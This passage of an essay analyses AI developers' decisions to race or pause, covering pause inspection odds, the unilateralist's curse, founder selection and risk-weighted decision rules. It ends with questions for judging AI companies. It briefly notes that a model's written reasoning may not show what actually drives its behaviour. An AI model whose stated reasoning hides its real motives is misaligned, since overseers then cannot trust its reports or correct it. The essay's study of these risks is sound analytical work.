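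Evaluators also can't certify that a finished model is safe. Fortune reports that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what really drives its behavior, and OpenAI accepts that this is a risk. An agreement that ends the pause "when the models are safe" therefore depends on something nobody can yet measure. Inspectors inside a company can, however, check whether it has stopped a particular training run.

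### How a pause goes wrong

A secret project is the most obvious danger. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding one. If the project needs a year, they have a 72% chance of finding it before it finishes. If it needs six months, the chance is 47%, barely above the 44% at which the prisoner's dilemma became a stag hunt. If it needs only three months, the chance is 27%, and a builder again does better by cheating. As AI speeds up research, inspectors will have to find secret projects faster to remain as useful as they are now.

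Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that a builder wrongly concludes its rival is cheating and resumes development, the pause has a 34% chance of collapsing within two years, even if nobody has cheated. Builders could lower that risk by letting the accused company open its records before anyone resumes.

A vague trigger lets each company decide for itself when the pause applies. Executives who promise to stop "if the danger becomes too great" will have to admit they have reached that point just when admitting it is hardest. OpenAI's rules for its own training runs are less vague. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agreement between companies could likewise require a halt once a model passes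 a named test, without a further vote on whether the result is serious.

Companies also need to agree beforehand on how the pause will end. In the stag hunt with doom at −20, neither builder wants to cheat while the risk is above the break-even point of 4.8%. If safety work halves a 10% risk each year, the risk will fall below that point after about 13 months. Each builder would then gain by racing if the other stayed paused, so a successful pause would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Unless the builders had already agreed on how to resume together, they could rush back into the race and undo some of the safety gains.

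A sudden restart could also be dangerous. According to a reply in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, progress may partly catch up with its old trend after a slowdown, so powerful AI would arrive later but leave people less time to deal with its most dangerous stage. Companies could limit this by restarting in steps, with a cap on the size of each new training run.

Finally, a pause may leave out some of the rivals that matter. Scientific American quotes a sceptic who said of the June proposal that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk supported slowing down three months later, but has not yet had to give anything up. The discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* includes the objection that a lone halt isn't credible without assurances.

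*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* disputes Leicht's related prediction that any pause politicians adopt would be a "second best" version, unilateral and without important supporting measures, and would be worse than no pause. That could be true of a long halt that outsiders ignored, but it is a weaker objection to Irving's plan, under which the company resumes work if nobody follows.

Builders inside an agreement can stop for roughly as long as their lead over those outside it without falling behind. A complete halt of 90 days would use up nearly all of the three-month lead over open-weight models. The wait Amodei proposes would use up less, since research would continue with older models. For a halt of a year or two, the builders would have to bring the outsiders into the agreement or slow them down, for example by denying them chips.

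## Checking whether the builder is rational

A builder that joins a pause still has to judge when the danger has fallen far enough to resume. Every model so far assumes that the builder's estimates of such things are right on average, that it acts in its own interests, and that maximising expected value is the way to serve them. Any of these assumptions could be false. Even if every builder's estimates are right on average, a project that harms them all may still go ahead.

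### When the most optimistic builder decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a couple of dozen rabbits from England, remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can start something that affects them all, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens.

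Suppose building is really worth −1, and five builders each estimate its value independently. Their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A builder goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires overestimating the value by more than 1. The chance of that is 15.9%, so each builder has an 84.1% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one of them builds.

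| Number of builders | Building is worth −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

None of these builders is biased, and the average of their estimates will probably be close to the truth. But the highest estimate determines what happens, and the highest of five is on average 1.16 too high.

In the original version, everyone wants what is best for all and disagrees only about what that is. The self-interested version is the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil field at auction, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win and therefore to pay too much. A builder that finds itself going ahead while equally capable people hold back should therefore suspect its own estimate. In the AI race, a company's main rivals are also building, so their choices give it no reason for such doubt.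 The people who held back are mostly those who could have founded an AI company and chose not to, and a chief executive seldom has to deal with them directly.

The 58% figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably similar. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance that any of them built would be only 16%, but they couldn't then discover the error by comparing their assessments.

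The curse also applies when any one builder can block something good. Suppose a joint pause is actually worth +1 to each of five builders, but fails if any of them thinks its value is negative. The pause then has the same 58% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy: sharing information, adjusting one's own estimate for the unilateralist's curse, and letting the group decide. Their model gives these results for five builders and a project worth −1.

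| How the builders decide | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| The tallest chief executive decides for everyone | 16% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 1.3% |

Even the absurd second rule helps a lot, because it takes the decision away from the most optimistic builder.

All the remedies have limits. Competitors may be unable to share what they know without giving away secrets, and people who share everything often still disagree. If there is a vote, someone has to decide who can take part. A vote among builders excludes everyone who thought building was a bad idea and never acquired the ability. National laws can bind the companies in one country, but then the most optimistic country decides whether advanced AI gets built.

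A builder can allow for the curse without talking to anyone by going ahead only if its estimate is well above zero. If such projects are good as often as bad, and their true values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 for two builders and about 1 for four. With four builders, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%. It also lowers the chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead, from almost 100% to 94%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could often do this calculation.

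*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own impressions. A rational builder would notice that its decision matters only if nobody else builds, in which case the others have probably all judged the project to be bad and its own favourable impression is probably wrong. But it can't hold back every time. If all the builders did that, none could infer the others' impressions from their restraint, and each could trust its own impression again. So a builder with a favourable impression should go ahead only some of the time. With fifteen builders whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and mistakes in either direction equally bad, that is about 15% of the time. A bad project then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all the builders were naive, but a good one goes unbuilt 18%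 of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The same post cites a study of American federal auctions in which companies adjusted very well for the winner's curse. Those companies bid often and could learn from overpaying. AI companies have had no such experience with superintelligence, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this makes them more prone to a version of the winner's curse.

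Another objection is that lone action has usually turned out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that society already discourages dissenters more than enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this about the past, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, explains why the curse often does little damage. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug can safely send it to the next stage, because later trials can catch the mistake. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology, and he names future AI as a case of all three. That seems the right distinction, since a society can tolerate many overoptimistic inventors if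 it survives their mistakes.

### Who ends up in charge

Even if people's estimates of the risk are right on average, the estimates of those who run AI companies may not be. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and a hundred people could each found an AI company. A quarter of them think the risk is 5%, a quarter 10%, a quarter 25% and a quarter 40%, so their average estimate is right. If all of them have a break-even risk of 15%, the fifty who think the risk is 5% or 10% will found companies. The founders' average estimate is 7.5%, and if they compare estimates, they will find that they broadly agree.

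Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, think something like this happened. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the people who really understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and that those who did had found some way to convince themselves that things would be fine.

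But several founders have stated high estimates of the risk, which we would not expect if selection simply favoured people who see little danger. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from the same supplement, quotes Altman writing in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* finds that the heads of specialised AI companies warn about extinction, while most chief executives of the big technology companies dismiss it. Selection may therefore favour people with a high break-even risk instead. In the example, someone who thinks the risk is 25% will also found a company if they would accept 30%, or if they are confident their own company will be the safe one.

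The leaders don't seem ignorant of the arguments either. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all participants from leading companies reported regular internal discussions about self-improving AI, and one said the leaders brought up the dangers unprompted. Familiarity with the arguments seems to go with concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety worried least about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it.

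The evidence for overconfidence comes mostly from start-ups in general. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that founders are famously optimistic, overconfident and tolerant of risk, partly because of how investors finance start-ups. This may not apply to AI, because overestimating next year's sales is a different mistake from underestimating the chance of extinction, and a company with thousands of employees can check its founder's guesses. But founders still run several of the leading companies, and the past decade has rewarded their optimism. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, which distils a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, describes Altman's unshakable belief that bigger models would keep getting better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind doubted it and fell behind. Altman was right about what AI would be able to do, but that is weak evidence that he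 is right that people can control it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AI researchers have grown used to terrible odds. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually trade estimates of the chance of doom that exceed 10%. A field can get used to needless danger without anyone intending harm. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 operations, until simple monitoring standards cut the rate about a hundredfold.

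The comparison with bridges is not quite fair. A new bridge usually isn't much better than the old road, so the engineer's break-even risk is tiny, whereas someone who hopes for a cure for ageing from AI may have a high one. But if AI builders are used to risks that other engineers would find unacceptable, they may not be looking very hard for ways to reduce them.

Builders can also reason their way to the answer that suits them. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, argues that people flatter themselves about their motives, and that Amodei's call for a slowdown mixes sincere worry with self-interest. Goertzel, who also works on AGI and rejects the view that it would kill everyone, admits to the same failing. His theory draws on Freud and evolutionary biology and would be hard to test. But even slight self-deception could change a builder's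 decision. If its break-even risk is 10% and an honest estimate would be 12%, it has to lower its estimate by only two points, and the evidence is consistent with anything from about 1% to 40%.

### Bad incentives, mistaken beliefs or glory

People usually blame incentives when builders continue despite their own warnings. Each builder expects others to go ahead if it stops, and the work brings money and fame. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is part of the story, but think that people who rely on it are "somewhat overdoing things". They think most builders are mistaken, either too optimistic about a favorite solution or repeating that AI could kill everyone without picturing their own friends and children dead. They add that the usual excuse, that China would otherwise get there first, is not what people said when OpenAI began. It therefore doesn't explain well why builders started,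 though it could still be a good reason to continue.

Musk's account of himself fits the incentive story better. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. Even if it turned out badly, he added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

That last remark suggests a third explanation. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, thinks that some builders want to be the ones who created humanity's successor. In an April interview, he called this an "ego-religious intuition" (Singju Post, 2026). In an earlier interview, he said that builders who believe they will die either way "prefer to light the fire and see what happens" (Cockatoo transcript). Some of the evidence is secondhand. In a fuller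 transcript of the earlier interview (Singju Post, 2025), the host describes what chief executives have said in private, but he usually heard it from a friend who had been in the room.

There is some public evidence for the third explanation too. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI with rewards, asking whether it would be so bad if AI replaced us. Zhou (2026) reports with some dismay in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that Musk has since written that being a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence would be a good fate for humanity.

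A builder with such wishes isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose success is worth 1, abstaining 0 and catastrophe −9. Building is then the better choice if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. If pride in having made humanity's successor makes catastrophe half as bad, that threshold rises to 18%. If the glory also doubles the value of success, it rises to 31%. If the builder is instead sure that a rival's AI will kill it anyway, abstaining is also worth −9, and it should build at any risk short of certainty. That last conclusion follows from the assumed values, but it depends on the builder being right about the rival.

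Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. VandeHei writes that Amodei's hero is another physicist, Leo Szilard, who also feared a German bomb and helped to start the American project, then fought to restrain the bomb's use.

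The explanations call for different responses. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief and a law can change incentives, but neither will do much about a wish for glory unless people come to admire restraint more. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another part of the supplement, offers a test of the incentive explanation. A company that really thinks its rivals force it to race should be begging world leaders to stop everyone.

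By that test, the record for 2026 is mixed. Harris told TMZ, in *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026), that new evidence and tests had frightened the chief executives, who then asked for a slower pace. If so, their beliefs respond to evidence. But they have not asked for a halt, and they are still building. Mistaken beliefs probably explain why most of them entered the race, and incentives probably explain why they find it so hard to leave. The wish for glory seems important for a few individuals, but one such person could be enough for advanced AI to be built.

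### How a company can act against its own people

A company can also take a risk that nobody in it wants to take. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a company that must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share for certain. Since the company can't lose more than everything it has, the first option costs it 10% of its value on average and the second about 20%. If it follows its financial interests, it will choose the first, even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

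The post describes several ways this could happen without anyone being malicious. The company may hire people who sincerely underestimate the risk. Employees may see that objecting alone achieves nothing, because the company will replace anyone who objects with someone who doesn't. Or each team may know only part of the danger. Suppose nobody in the company would accept a risk above 5%, everyone starts at 2%, and three teams each find a different warning sign that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Each team then puts the risk at about 4% and carries on. If they had shared what they knew, they would all have put it at 14% and stopped.

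An OpenAI employee who replied to the post thinks only some of these mechanisms are real. The employee called selective hiring "very real", because many people who fear extinction refuse to join, and many who do join leave because of the stress. The employee also said that managers promote people for work that obviously helps the company, so safety research does best when it improves the product or prevents an embarrassment. But by the same account, teams keep few secrets from one another, and the employee could think of only one colleague who might have lost a job for acting on such fears, in complicated circumstances. The employee guessed that most of the staff didn't take the risk of extinction seriously. That is one person's impression, and the petition of July 2026 suggests that more of the staff now do.

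Another commenter thinks a different mechanism is at least as important, in which employees support a risky decision, so the company isn't overriding their wishes. Like the supporters of Plan C, they may believe that a less careful company would gain power if theirs went bankrupt.

An outsider therefore can't infer much about a company's decisions from the good character of the people who work there. A chief executive also can't assume that the company will do what he or she would do in its place.

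### Is expected value the right standard?

A builder with accurate beliefs and control of its company might still reject expected value as a guide. Some philosophers and economists think it is rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes, or to avoid gambles with unknown odds. We can apply these rules to the earlier example with four outcomes, where building has the higher expected value if loss of control is less than 5.9 times as bad as success is good (*L* < 5.9).

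The simplest alternative is maximin, under which the builder chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building is loss of control, or misuse if *L* is below 1, and abstaining is worth 0, so the builder should abstain whatever *L* is. The main objection is that maximin ignores probabilities. It would give the same answer if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, and it would rule out driving to work for an ordinary day's pay. It also gives no clear answer if a rival might lose control of its own AI, because abstaining then has the same worst outcome as building.

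The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), proposes a less extreme rule called risk-weighted expected utility. The builder starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it in turn, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. In the example, the builder is certain to get at least −*L*. It has a 90% chance of getting at least −1, an 80% chance of getting at least −0.1, and a 70% chance of getting +1. The value of building is therefore

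−*L* + *r*(0.9)(*L* − 1) + *r*(0.8)(0.9) + *r*(0.7)(1.1)

If *r*(*p*) is *p*, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious builder might use *p*² instead, which gives less weight to the better outcomes. The value of building is then 0.305 − 0.19*L*, so building is the better choice only if *L* is below about 1.6.

The main objection to Buchak's rule is that people who follow it may not carry out their own plans. Suppose someone who uses *p*² is about to toss a coin. Heads brings 5, and tails brings a choice between nothing and a gamble with an even chance of −1 or +2. Before the toss, a plan to gamble on tails is worth 1.44 and a plan to decline is worth 1.25, so this person plans to gamble. Once the coin lands tails, however, the gamble alone is worth −0.25, and they decline it. Buchak's defenders can answer that a sensible person would stick to the plan. Still, a tendency to abandon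 plans is a drawback in a builder whose safety may depend on carrying out a plan to pause.

A third approach deals with unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose the colour. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Under a well-known rule from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the builder judges each option by its expected value under the least favourable probabilities it takes seriously. If the chance of loss of control is anywhere from 1% to 40%, and the chance of success changes to match, a builder following this rule would use 40%. Building is then the better choice only if *L* is below 0.73. If the builder instead gave equal weight to the most and least favourable probabilities, the limit would be 2.4.

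The trouble with this rule is that its answer depends on which probabilities the builder takes seriously. If the builder adds one more expert, who puts the risk at 70%, it should abstain even if loss of control would do it no harm, because success would be too unlikely to make up for the other dangers. A builder that wanted to go ahead could just as easily find a reason to leave that expert out.

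| Standard | Building is better if *L* is below |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 5.9 |
| Risk-weighted, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 1.6 |
| Equal weight on the best and worst probabilities | 2.4 |
| Worst probabilities only | 0.73 |
| Maximin | Never |

All the alternatives favour abstaining here, but only because abstaining is safe in the example. Suppose instead that abstaining leaves a 20% chance of losing *L* to a rival's AI, and that *L* is 10. Building is then better than abstaining by 1.59 under expected value and by 2.0 under Buchak's rule with *p*². The cautious builder has a stronger preference for building in this case because it sees building as protection against the rival.

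For a self-interested builder, expected value still seems the best place to start. The builder's utilities already reflect how much risk it will accept, so a further penalty for risk may count its risk aversion twice. But if building is only slightly better by expected value, the builder should consider that every other standard would favor stopping, provided that stopping is safe.

### Questions for judging a builder

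An outsider can't see a builder's reasoning directly but can put some questions about it to the chief executive and others to people who have worked at the company.

1. What does the builder think is the probability of catastrophe, what does it count as one, and who made the estimate? A figure from someone whose fortune doesn't depend on it is worth more.
2. At what probability would it stop? If it named the figure years ago and has raised it since, it should be able to say what it learned.
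3. Why do equally well-informed people think that building is a mistake? A builder that can explain their view only by their ignorance or timidity has probably not allowed for the winner's curse.
4. Would it stop if all its rivals did? If it says yes, we can ask what it has done to bring that about.
5. When did evidence last lead it to do something that cost it money or part of its lead? A builder whose every discovery turns out to favour going faster is probably not learning much from its discoveries.
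6. Does it give the same account of the danger to everyone? Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's existence was missing from the concerns he listed to Congress in 2023.
7. How many of the employees who objected to an important decision still work there two years later, and did anyone answer their objections?
8. Do the people who assess risks soften their findings before the leadership sees them? Former members of those teams are the best people to ask.
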